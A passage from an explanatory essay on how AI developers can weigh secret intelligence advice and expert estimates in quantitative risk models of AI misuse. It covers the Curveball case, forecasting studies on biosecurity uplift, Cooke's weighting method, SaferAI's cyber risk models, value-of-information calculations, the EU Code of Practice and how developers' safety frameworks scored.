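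Even insiders assumed there was more evidence. A foreign intelligence service handled Curveball and refused US requests to question him. A CIA division chief said an officer of that service told him privately in autumn 2002 that Curveball might be a fabricator. The division chief passed the warning on but thought it was "no big deal", because he assumed the agencies had other sources. Military intelligence officers saw themselves as a "conduit" for Curveball's claims and left analysts to decide whether he was telling the truth.

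The commission could work this out because it had full access to the agencies' documents. A developer will not have that access, but it can ask whether a piece of advice comes from one source or several, whether the agency has questioned the source directly, and whether the developer's other advisers rely on the same source. Agencies can often answer these questions without identifying anyone, unless very few people could have known the secret.

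### How often are experts right?

Advisers can be wrong even when their sources are honest and independent. Some of the most relevant evidence comes from a 2025 study of how AI might help people cause epidemics, summarised in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (generalists with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose.

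The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI models could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The experts also thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, the median estimate was 1.25%, but it fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

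Most participants did not expect an AI model to match the virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

A developer that accepted the experts' dates would have used the 0.3% estimate for several more years, even though the condition for their 1.5% estimate had already been met. The experts' mistake about the date does not show that 1.5% was wrong. Nobody can easily check that figure, because even if the true risk were five times higher or lower, the most likely outcome for 2028 would be no epidemic.

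The institute's next study found an error in the opposite direction. The non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete basic laboratory tasks, randomly assigning them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from mid-2025, some without their biological safeguards. Before the results were known, the institute asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict how many novices would complete all three of the most important tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues compare the predictions with the results in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

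| Group | Predicted success with internet only | Predicted success with AI as well |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The percentages correspond to about five successful novices in the internet group and four in the AI group. Such a small trial could easily have missed a modest benefit from AI. If the true success rate with AI had been 10%, there would have been about a one in ten chance that four or fewer of the 77 people in that group succeeded. But a true rate of 27%, the median prediction, would almost never have produced so few successes.

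The virologists knew the most about laboratory work but made the worst predictions. However, there were only 17 of them, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The result is a reason to consult good forecasters as well as specialists, but not to replace the specialists.

The forecasters adjusted their estimates of epidemic risk only slightly when they learned the trial's results. Of the 65 who answered a later survey, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and 9 raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This may be reasonable, because the trial measured one part of the risk at one time. The forecasters also expected newer models to help more, and said their median estimate would rise to 0.7% if a later trial found a success rate of 25% with AI and 5% without it.

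In these studies, experts underestimated how soon AI would do well on a test and overestimated how much it would help novices in a laboratory, so a developer can't correct for expert error by moving every estimate in the same direction. Both predictions required knowledge of AI as well as biology. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in a workshop with 22 specialists considered people with both kinds of knowledge essential for meaningful estimates and very hard to find.

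### Cooke's method

Developers can also measure how reliable an expert is. In the late 1980s, the mathematician Roger Cooke proposed testing experts on calibration questions, which are questions from their own field whose answers the analyst already knows or will soon learn. This test is especially useful when experts can't explain their reasoning, because the analyst only needs to compare their answers with the facts.

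In a typical study, experts give a low, a middle and a high value for each question. They should think there is a 5% chance that the truth is below the low value, a 50% chance that it is below the middle value and a 5% chance that it is above the high value. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016 (the answer was 200).

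The analyst then gives each expert two scores. The first, statistical accuracy, measures whether the truth falls inside the expert's ranges as often as it should. Over ten questions, the truth should fall outside the range between the expert's low and high estimates about once. If it fell outside at least seven times, the expert would almost certainly be overconfident, because a well-calibrated expert would do that badly only about once in 110,000 tests. The second score, informativeness, is higher for narrower ranges. It is needed because an expert who always answered "between zero and a billion" would rarely be wrong but would give the analyst little useful information. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, and usually gives no weight to experts whose accuracy is below a cut-off.

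The final step is to combine the experts' answers to the questions that matter. Suppose one expert expects 0 to 1 successful attacks a year and another expects 10 to 11. Averaging the ends of their ranges would give 5 to 6, a range both experts consider very unlikely. Cooke's method averages their probabilities instead, so the result includes both experts' ranges. For the question about ground beef, the average of the experts' middle values was 533, but the middle value of their combined probabilities was close to the correct answer of 200.

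Past studies suggest that testing experts is worthwhile. *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* (Colson and Cooke) reports that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) examined 49 studies with 530 experts. It calculated weights for the experts from 80% of the calibration questions in each study and tested them on the rest. Combining the experts' judgments with these weights scored better than weighting them equally in 42 of the 49 studies. The weighted combination was slightly less accurate statistically but much more informative.

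Weighting the experts helps less if a developer only wants a single best estimate. Averaging the experts' middle values typically produced errors 1.65 times as large as those from the weighted combination, and 1.46 times as large as those from combining the probabilities with equal weights. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking for ranges and combining them properly. The weights reduced the typical error by only about another 12%.

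Other researchers have found weaker evidence for the weights. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, describe an early test by Robert Clemen in which weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily have been chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in 28 studies, but no significant advantage when they expanded the sample to 40. These researchers removed one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested them on the missing question. Colson and Cooke argue that this is unfair to the method, because removing a question that an expert did badly on improves the expert's score and so gives them extra weight on that question.

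The objection to the critics' test is sound, but most of the evidence for the method comes from its inventor and his co-authors. The method is also "fairly demanding", according to Hanea and Nane's *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*. Analysts in the 33 studies had to find between 7 and 17 calibration questions for each panel.

A developer could try a simpler version with an agency by asking its analysts to predict figures in upcoming public reports, such as the number of attacks on utilities last year. But a short test would measure their reliability only roughly. An analyst who answered 8 out of 10 yes-or-no questions correctly could have a true accuracy from about 44% to 97%. The agency may also know more, or less, about secret matters than about those in public reports.

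### Checks when the basis is hidden

A developer that cannot test its advisers can still ask them to state their conclusions in standard terms. US and UK intelligence analysts, for example, use set phrases to describe how likely something is.

| US term | Probability | UK term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
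| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

If a US agency told the developer it was "likely" that there were 60 groups rather than 30, and the agency knew everything relevant that the developer knew, the expected harm would be about $70M to $81M. If the agency said "unlikely" instead, the expected harm would be about $54M to $65M.

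Analysts in both countries can rate their confidence in a judgement as low, moderate or high, separately from likelihood. Confidence reflects the quality of the evidence, so an analyst might say that something is likely but have low confidence because the judgement relies on one untested source. With low confidence, the developer would calculate the same expected harm as with high confidence, but it should expect the estimate to change more as new evidence arrives and has more reason to look for that evidence.

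Ordinary words can mislead. The 2002 estimate on Iraq described the source Curveball as "credible". Analysts apparently meant only that his claims were technically plausible, but policymakers could easily have taken it to mean that he was reliable. Standard terms reduce this kind of confusion, but a judgement that uses them can still be wrong, as the agencies' "high confidence" conclusion about Iraq's biological weapons was.

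The developer should also ask what would change the adviser's mind. In the utilities example, an agency might say that it would lower its estimate if several groups turned out to be the same people using different names. The developer would then know when to ask again. An adviser who cannot think of anything that would change their mind might say "too low" whatever the truth was, so the developer learns very little from their advice. Some analysts reached that point with Iraq. Satellite images showed a wall blocking the route that Curveball said the mobile facilities took, and analysts speculated that the Iraqis had put up a temporary wall to deceive them. United Nations inspectors searched for years and found no mobile facilities, and the CIA concluded that the facilities were well hidden.

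Next, the developer can test how much its decision depends on the advice. In the example, it planned to strengthen its safeguards if its AI model would add more than $60M of expected harm a year. Because the model doubles attackers' chance of success, the harm it adds equals the harm expected without it. The developer estimated this at $58.5M before the advice and about $73M after. The advice therefore changes the decision, and would do so even if the adviser were much less reliable. The estimate would pass $60M if the adviser were just 1.2 times as likely to say "too low" when there were 60 groups as when there were 30. If the threshold were $80M, the adviser would have to be more than eight times as likely to say "too low" for the estimate to pass it, so the developer would need better evidence.

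Other parameters may matter more than the number of groups. If a successful attack costs $10M, the added harm would be $9M with 30 groups and $18M with 60. If it costs $250M, the added harm would be $225M with 30 groups and $450M with 60. The developer would make the same decision with 30 groups as with 60 in either case, so it should ask about the cost of an attack instead. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, give every parameter a range and run many simulations with values drawn from those ranges. A developer can run these simulations with and without a piece of advice to see how much the result changes. Jackson and colleagues suggest that an inaccurate parameter may matter less if large changes to it barely affect the final estimate, but warn that small changes to the inputs of some risk models greatly change the results.

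Finally, the developer should record the advice separately from its own estimate. For the utilities, it would write down its original probability of 30%, the adviser's exact words, the date, the assumed reliability figures of 80% and 20%, and the new probability of 63%. If the adviser later withdrew the advice, the developer could return to 30%. Before the Iraq war, US agencies had no uniform rule for recalling discredited reports, and the CIA did not formally withdraw Curveball's until May 2004, more than a year after the invasion. The date matters because advice about AI can become outdated within months, as the biology experts' forecasts did. After several years, the developer could also use these records to work out how often each adviser had been right.

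### Should unseen advice count at all?

A sceptic might say that a developer should give no weight to advice if it cannot see the basis for it. The developer invented the figures of 80% and 20%, so the 63% that Bayes' rule produces is partly invented too. An auditor cannot check reasoning that even the developer has not seen. If developers act on unexplained advice, an agency that wants a model delayed or released for its own reasons could influence them just by claiming to have secret evidence.

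But giving the advice no weight also means assuming that the adviser would say "too low" equally often whether there were 30 groups or 60. That is hard to believe of an agency whose job is to track these groups. The developer's own figure of 30 was also partly a guess, and ignoring the agency would not make it more reliable. If the developer isn't sure how reliable the adviser is, it can do the calculation for a range of advisers. The probability of 60 groups runs from 40% for an adviser who raises many false alarms to 89% for a very accurate one, and the added harm is above $60M across that range.

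The sceptic is right about advisers with a strong interest in the answer, who may well say the same thing whatever the truth is. The sceptic also has a good case when the advice would justify weaker safeguards. A developer that wants to release its model has a reason to welcome a secret assurance that there are few attackers, and other people will suffer most of the harm if the assurance is wrong. Jackson and colleagues observe that risk models may need conservative assumptions when developers or regulators use them to enforce limits on risk, while rougher estimates may be enough for choosing which safeguards to work on first. Similarly, a developer could strengthen its safeguards fairly readily on advice it cannot check, but require evidence that an independent reviewer can examine before relaxing them.

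## When should a developer bring in risk-modelling specialists?

A developer can get good advice and still combine it badly. In the utilities example, a police agency might know that 60 criminal groups attack utilities, and a network defender might know that most attempts fail at the third step. Neither is likely to notice that multiplying average success rates hides the effect of the most skilled groups. Risk-modelling specialists can spot this problem without secret information or hacking experience, because they know how to break a scenario into quantities, get estimates from other people and combine the results.

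A modelling mistake can matter as much as missing secret information. Suppose a safeguard costs $30M a year and would halve the harm that the developer's AI model adds. If 30 equally skilled groups attack utilities, the AI model adds $45M of harm, so the safeguard would prevent $22.5M and isn't worth buying. If half of the groups are far more skilled than the rest, as in the earlier version of the example, the AI model adds about $109M, so the safeguard would prevent about $54M and is worth buying. A risk-modelling specialist would know to ask how skilled the groups are, though someone else would have to answer.

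### SaferAI's method

In December 2025, SaferAI, a French non-profit, published one of the most detailed accounts of how specialists build a risk model. In it, Murray and colleagues describe a six-step method. They expect the method to work for cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but when they published, they had tested it in depth only on cyberattacks.

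The modellers first choose scenarios. They list types of attacker, from amateur hackers to the most capable states, along with types of target and types of attack. Combining the lists gives 560 possible scenarios, most of which they discard as implausible. They favour attacks that were common in the past and ones where they expect AI to help. This approach could miss an entirely new kind of attack, which they accept because they look only 12 months ahead.

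Next, they break each scenario into the same four factors as the utilities formula. They divide the chance of success into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 tactics. They leave out any step that an attacker could fail without the whole attack failing.

Smaller steps are easier to estimate and to match with a test, but if a step is split too finely, experts' estimates may not fit together. Two experts may agree on how often attackers get into a network. But when an analyst asks them about parts of that step, one may imagine a stolen password and the other a software flaw. Multiplying their answers could produce an estimate for an attack that nobody would carry out.

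The third step is to estimate the risk without AI, using incident records, published statistics and case studies. An expert in the field reviews every estimate. To test this review, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified 3 of the 12 probabilities they sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. One reviewer is a very small sample, but a developer could test an adviser who cannot explain their reasoning in the same way. If the adviser misses obvious errors, their approval of the other numbers is weak evidence that those numbers are right.

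The analysts then link the risk to test scores. They take a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for AI models, rank its tasks by difficulty and pick about five. For each task, they ask experts to imagine a model that can reliably solve that task but none harder, and to estimate how likely a criminal group with full access to the model would be to complete a given step of the attack.

Suppose the experts put the chance of passing the third step at a utility at 0.1 without AI, 0.2 with a model that can solve a medium benchmark task and 0.35 with one that can solve the hardest. A developer whose model solves the medium task would use 0.2, as in the utilities example. If its next model solved the hardest task, the developer could raise its estimate of the added harm from 30 groups from $45M to $112.5M without consulting the experts again. This link between tasks and probabilities is only as good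 as the benchmark, and it stops being useful once models solve every task, because the scores can no longer show further progress.

### Getting estimates from experts

Specialists obtain these estimates through structured elicitation, the best-known form of which is the Delphi method. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) lists the method's core principles as repeated rounds of estimates, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction between the experts. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a senior colleague.

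Murray and colleagues use a variant called IDEA, which stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Each expert first works alone, giving the lowest and highest plausible values for every quantity, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the two extremes. The experts then discuss their answers and reasons in a workshop led by superforecasters, and revise their estimates privately.

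The discussion is useful because experts often disagree only because they have interpreted the question differently. One might put the chance of passing the third step at 0.05 and another at 0.4, because the first is picturing a large utility with its own security team and the second a small utility without one. The average of their estimates would fit neither utility. A good facilitator would notice the misunderstanding and ask about each kind of utility separately.

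Murray and colleagues report that a single risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people with a rare combination of skills. For a model with ten factors and five levels of AI ability, each expert must give 50 estimates, with a range and a reason for each. The method gives every expert equal weight, unlike Cooke's.

A much larger panel can answer broader questions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round Delphi study with 272 AI experts. They judged that, under business as usual, 18 of 24 risks had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome (for example, more than a million deaths or $100B in losses) within five years. A developer could use the results to decide which risks to model first, but they don't include estimates of the number of groups or the rate of failure.

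### Simulation and dependent steps

The analysts combine the estimates by running the simulations mentioned in the previous section, called Monte Carlo simulations. Each run uses one expert's ranges, and together the runs show how likely each level of expected harm is, given what the experts believe.

Using one expert's answers throughout each run preserves the relationship between them. Suppose one expert expects one successful attack a year costing $20M, and another expects three costing $100M each. Their annual totals are $20M and $300M, which average $160M. Averaging their answers to each question first would give two attacks costing $60M each, or $120M. The lower figure is wrong because it ignores the fact that the expert who expects more attacks also expects costlier ones.

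Steps can also depend on one another, so Murray and colleagues make each step's probability conditional on the previous step, as in the utilities formula. They also build separate models for attackers of different ability. For the utilities, the 15 skilled groups would have one model and the 15 unskilled groups another. The skilled groups would account for about $108M of the $109M, so the developer would also learn which attackers its safeguards need to stop.

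Some dependencies between factors remain. More groups may attack when success becomes more likely, which Murray and colleagues do not model. Jackson and colleagues observe that an AI model that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at others too. They recommend using few factors, because the number of possible links grows quickly, from 10 pairs with 5 factors to 45 with 10, and capturing them all becomes impractical.

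### What the cyber models found

SaferAI and its partners applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) reports that the leading AI models of autumn 2025 raised the expected harm in seven of the nine. Amateur phishing had the largest relative increase. In some scenarios AI mainly brought in more attackers, and in others it made attacks more successful or more damaging.

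The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate the effects of AI, and nine accepted. Those experts provided estimates for only one of the nine risk models, which covers ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight models, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model, to play five imaginary experts, and a human expert checked the answers for implausible ones.

The researchers compared the human and simulated experts on the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' estimates of the chance of passing each step were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Because these gaps multiplied, the humans' estimate of the increase in total harm could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. The humans made mistakes too.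 One gave an estimate with AI that was only a third of the figure without it, apparently because they overlooked the starting value.

AI seemed to reduce harm in only two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools would sometimes mislead or slow down capable attackers. But the researchers found that the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than those in the original estimates. If an attack usually costs $1M but occasionally $50M, leaving out the rare cases lowers the average even if nothing has become safer. The reduction may therefore come partly from how the simulated experts answered.

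Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures. Much of the data they wanted was not public, especially data on failed attacks and the number of attackers. They assumed that attackers could use an AI model with no safeguards, and they did not model how defenders would respond. They consider the results more suitable for comparing risks and deciding which to work on first.

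Jackson and colleagues also point out that using an AI model to estimate the dangers of AI models is circular. A model that underrates what AI can do would make AI look safer than it is. A developer that used its own model would have another reason to doubt the estimates, because the model might have picked up the company's assumptions in training.

### What is better information worth?

Before paying for this work, a developer can calculate how much a better answer could be worth, which specialists call the value of information. This value depends on whether the answer could change a decision.

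Suppose the developer is again considering the $30M safeguard, and all groups are equally skilled. Before hearing any advice, it thinks there is a 70% chance of 30 groups and a 30% chance of 60, so it estimates that its model adds $58.5M of harm a year. The safeguard would halve that harm, preventing $29.25M. This is slightly less than the safeguard costs, so the developer would not buy it.

Now suppose the developer could learn the true number. If it were 30, the developer still wouldn't buy the safeguard and would have gained nothing. If it were 60, the safeguard would prevent $45M of harm for $30M, a net benefit of $15M. There is a 30% chance of that, so the information is worth:

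0.3 × ($45M − $30M) = $4.5M a year

Real advice is less reliable and so worth less. The adviser in the previous section says "too low" 80% of the time if there are 60 groups and 20% of the time if there are 30. The developer would buy the safeguard only after hearing "too low". It would gain $15M a year when the adviser was right and lose $7.5M when the adviser was wrong, because with 30 groups the safeguard prevents only $22.5M of harm:

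0.3 × 0.8 × $15M − 0.7 × 0.2 × $7.5M = $2.55M a year

The cost of the safeguard makes a large difference to these values.

| Yearly cost of the safeguard | Decision without more information | Most that learning the number of groups could be worth |
|---|---|---|
| $20M | Buy | Nothing |
| $25M | Buy | $1.75M a year |
| $30M | Do not buy | $4.5M a year |
| $40M | Do not buy | $1.5M a year |
| $50M | Do not buy | Nothing |

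If the safeguard costs $20M, it is worth buying even if there are only 30 groups, and if it costs $50M, it is too expensive even if there are 60. Information is worth most when the decision is close. At either of these prices, even an exact count of the groups would not change the decision, so the developer should not pay for one.

These calculations treat harm to utilities and their customers as if it were the developer's own loss. A developer that counted only its own losses would value the information much less and might never look for it.

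### When to hire a specialist

Expert panels are cheap by comparison. If nine experts each worked half-time for a month at an invented full-time rate of $20,000 a month, they would cost $90,000. The panel would cover that cost if it provided 2% of the $4.5M that a perfect answer would be worth in one year. Recruiting suitable experts is harder than paying them, as only nine of the 43 that SaferAI invited accepted.

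The developer should first check what it is missing. If it only needs to know how many relevant groups there are, it should ask an agency that tracks them, because a risk-modelling specialist won't know. If it doesn't understand why a laboratory step fails, it needs a scientist. A risk-modelling specialist is more useful when the developer already has several pieces of advice and cannot tell what they imply together about the risk.

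A developer is most likely to need risk-modelling specialists when an attack has many steps, or when the same cause affects several of them. Small errors multiply across steps. If a developer overestimates the probability of each of ten steps by 10%, its estimate of the attack's chance of success will be about 2.6 times too high. With two independent steps, the same errors would raise the estimate by only 21%, and a developer could reasonably do the calculation itself.

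Disagreement between experts is another good reason to bring in a specialist, who can find out whether the experts have different scenarios in mind and then calculate which disagreements affect the decision. If two experts disagree about the number of groups but both put it above 40, the developer doesn't need to settle the dispute, because the $30M safeguard is worth buying at any number above 40.

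Some scenarios are too vague to quantify. Loss of control is one, because experts have not yet agreed on the pathways to it. Murray and colleagues note that it also has no baseline without AI for comparison. A specialist could still help describe the pathways and leave the estimates until later. Murray and colleagues argue that this work is valuable even without numbers, because it exposes gaps in the evidence and steps where a safeguard would help most.

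Even when the scenario is clear, the evidence can also be too thin to support numbers. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses SaferAI's approach to translate developers' capability thresholds into expected harm. It gives provisional figures for cyberattacks but concludes that the public evidence on biological weapons cannot support any. Its work on biology is still useful as a list of the missing evidence. Government bodies may hold some of that evidence, and a developer could use such a list to ask them specific questions.

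### What the EU's code requires

A developer may need a documented risk model to comply with a rule, regardless of how useful the information is. The European Commission released its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI on 10 July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to companies that provide the most advanced models on the EU market, according to a statement by the experts who led its drafting, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*.

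Companies that sign the chapter commit to modelling each "systemic" risk, the Code's term for large-scale risks from the most advanced models, and to estimating how likely and severe it is. Their methods must be at least "state of the art". Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code does not define this phrase for risk modelling and that experts have not agreed on what it means. The Code also allows estimates in words or broad bands instead of precise numbers, so a company can comply without a simulation like SaferAI's.

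The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires outside help mainly with testing. Independent evaluators must test the AI model unless the company can show that it is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or cannot find a qualified evaluator, according to the encyclopedia article of the same name. The company should use its risk modelling to help design the tests, but it does not have to hire outsiders to build the risk model.

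Developers may find it harder to avoid using specialists if regulators start to expect quantitative methods. SaferAI would benefit from that, and several of its staff co-wrote the paper in which Jackson and colleagues argue for more quantitative modelling. Jackson and colleagues describe the gap in the Code accurately, but they are not neutral about how to fill it.

### Are the numbers falsely precise?

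Critics object that a long calculation can make guesses look like measurements. Some specialists at a workshop held by Jackson and colleagues also warned that extra detail could create "a false sense of accuracy", and doubted that the available data could justify very detailed models.

Anterola and colleagues, for example, start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500B a year, with a 90% range from $100B to $1T. They multiply it by other quantities, such as how much AI raises attackers' chance of success, and describe those quantities as their own illustrative assumptions. Any total from such a calculation could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, even if it is given to several digits.

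SaferAI's researchers reply that writing guesses down as numbers lets experts say exactly which ones they dispute. Events can also prove a number wrong. Murray and colleagues give the example of a risk model that predicts a tenfold increase in damage. If yearly losses then barely change, the analysts have to look for the error. A forecast that damage would rise "significantly" might seem consistent with almost any outcome.

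They also give ranges instead of single figures, which answers part of the objection. But the ranges come from the same experts as the best guesses, and Colson and Cooke's results suggest that many of these ranges will be unreliable. A simulation cannot correct a range that is too narrow. Checking forecasts against events is also difficult, because AI models, attackers and defences all change at once.

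Many decisions do not need an accurate estimate of total harm. Suppose one safeguard would halve the harm an AI model adds and another, at the same price, would cut it by a fifth. The first is better even if the estimate of total harm is off by a factor of two. Jackson and colleagues make a similar argument for building several simple risk models, because two models may give different totals but identify the same safeguard as most effective. This is less reassuring if both models use the same data.

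This reply does not help when a developer must decide whether a risk is above a fixed limit, because that decision depends on the total, and an average can even be the wrong measure. California's law on advanced AI, for example, concerns single incidents that cause more than $1B in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. An expected harm of $45M a year could come from roughly one $50M attack a year or from a 1% yearly chance of a $4.5B disaster, but only the disaster would exceed the law's limit. Murray and colleagues concede that their method probably underestimates total harm when rare disasters account for much of it, and recommend modelling such disasters separately.

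Developers can use fixed safety requirements alongside calculated totals. Touzet and colleagues compared five fields, including aviation, finance and nuclear power, and found that all five combine probability estimates with fixed requirements. A developer could likewise refuse to release a model that fails a particular test, and use estimates to choose between safeguards for models that pass.

### Who the specialists are and who pays them

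Few people specialise in modelling the risks of AI, and many of them work together. They include researchers at SaferAI, the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment. Developers can also hire analysts from nuclear engineering, insurance or finance, who have more experience of modelling but may know little about AI.

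SaferAI follows particular attacks from start to finish, while Jackson and some of her co-authors have proposed starting from the limit that matters to a regulator and mapping everything that could affect whether the risk exceeds it, including defences. The second approach suits decisions about thresholds, but each added cause makes the probabilities harder to estimate. An outcome with ten yes-or-no causes can require 1,024 probabilities, one for every combination.

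A developer can employ specialists or hire them as consultants, or governments and charities can fund them. SaferAI does not say in either of its two papers who funded its work on them, although the cyber paper acknowledges EU support for one of the outside authors. A developer that pays for a risk model can set the deadline and give the specialist access to unpublished tests, but it can also choose someone who is likely to reach a conclusion that suits it. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought that an organisation that works for developers should not later audit them.

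### Working with restricted information

A specialist can build most of a risk model without seeing any secrets. For the utilities, the specialist could set up the calculation with a public guess of 20 to 100 groups and test which inputs affect the decision. If only the number of groups matters, the developer needs to ask the agency only about that. This leaves room for other questions, since an agency can safely answer only a limited number.

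The specialist can also work out how precise the agency's answer has to be. If the agency replies that there are 50 to 99 groups, the $30M safeguard would prevent at least $37.5M of harm a year. The exact number would not change the decision, so the agency has no reason to disclose it.

When a calculation depends on several secret numbers, the specialist can give all of it to the agency, whose analysts would enter their own figures on their own computers and report only whether the safeguard is worth buying. The specialist would have to explain the calculation well enough for the analysts to notice if it did not fit what they knew. They might find, for example, that it does not account for groups that work together. They could ask for a change in general terms or, if even that would reveal too much, make the change themselves.

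Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop similarly suggested sharing the structure of a risk model more widely than its numbers, and giving people different amounts of detail according to their security clearance and legal role. The numbers are often more sensitive than the structure, but a detailed list of the steps towards a biological weapon could be dangerous without any numbers. For some scenarios, the specialist would therefore need a clearance too.

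## Can outsiders tell whether the advice was sound and independent?

Outsiders have to judge secret advice by what the developer and its advisers choose to publish. Suppose the developer in the utilities example writes, "We consulted government experts on cyberattacks." That could mean an agency corrected the number of groups, glanced at a draft, or objected to the whole risk model. A reader can't tell which without knowing what the developer asked and what it changed afterwards.

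### What developers publish about their advisers

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, compared the safety frameworks that developers had in force in 2025. Five developers had written something about how they chose and modelled risks.

| Developer | Whom it said it consulted | What it said came of the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Domain experts, forecasters and other developers | It left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments, as not yet well enough understood |
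| OpenAI | Academics, independent experts, industry bodies, and the US government and its partners | The advice informed its choice of risks, where appropriate |
| Google DeepMind | Nobody by name; it credited "early research" | It chose its risks by a process it did not describe |
| Meta | Governments, outside experts and other AI researchers | It would design new tests if workshops found new scenarios |
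| xAI | SecureBio, NIST, RAND and EBRC | They helped it define five steps towards a biological or chemical weapon that its models should not help with |

The institute found no public framework from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

xAI was the most specific about its advisers. A reader can look up SecureBio, which works on biosecurity, and judge whether it is qualified. Anthropic gave the clearest example of advice affecting a decision, but the decision was to leave a risk out, and a reader cannot see whether some of the experts disagreed. The comparison contains no estimate that any of the five changed because of an adviser. Such a change would be hard to interpret anyway, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not include complete risk models in their frameworks.

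Developers have disclosed more about flaws in their own products, such as those the US testing centre CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, than about what advisers told them about attackers. A company can safely describe a flaw after fixing it, but an estimate of how many groups want a weapon may stay secret for decades. Outsiders therefore see the advice that is easiest to publish, which may not be the most important.

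### How twelve frameworks scored

Stelling, Murray and colleagues, all currently or formerly at SaferAI, measured such promises more systematically in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They scored 12 developers' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A developer scored 0% on a criterion if it did not mention the subject and 100% if it met the highest standard. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". Two researchers split the initial scoring, and two others checked it for consistency.

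Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best commitment on each criterion would have scored 54%.

| What the developer promised | Scores |
|---|---|
| To seek outside guidance on how much risk to accept | Google DeepMind 10%, nearly all others 0% |
| To let outsiders vet or help design its capability tests | Nobody above 25% |
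| To let outsiders repeat its capability tests | Anthropic 50%, OpenAI 25% |
| To have outside audits or reviews | G42 90%, Anthropic 75%, OpenAI 50% |
| To share test results with the public, governments and others | Anthropic 77%, OpenAI and Microsoft 64%, Google DeepMind 43% |
| Not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings | All 12 developers 0% |

The promises to governments are narrower than the scores for sharing suggest. Anthropic committed to notifying a relevant authority if a model needed stronger protection than its second-lowest safety standard. Google DeepMind only aimed to inform governments, and only if a model both reached a critical capability and posed a material risk to public safety. OpenAI did not commit to alerting anyone outside the company if a model reached its critical level. All of this information would go from the developer to the government, so a high score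 doesn't show whether the developer reports the advice it gets back.

The zeros for non-interference matter most here. Suppose each of five experts has a 30% chance of approving a flawed risk model. If they judge independently, there is an 83% chance that at least one will approve it. A developer that is free to suppress the other reviews can usually find an endorsement to publish, and an outsider who reads it cannot tell whether the other experts objected.

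The audit scores also need careful interpretation. Anthropic promised a roughly annual outside review of whether it had followed its procedures, but explicitly excluded whether those procedures worked. The reviewer could therefore confirm that Anthropic had consulted an agency without assessing whether the advice was sound. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, scored best on audits, but Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework.

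A company's framework may also not reflect what it does. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. Another company might consult widely and write little about it. Rankings depend on the criteria. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind in this study, but another assessment, which also counted safety research and other practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. And the study covers a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026. The study is better evidence of what developers were willing to promise in 2025 than of how much they listened to advisers.

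### The US testing centre in 2026

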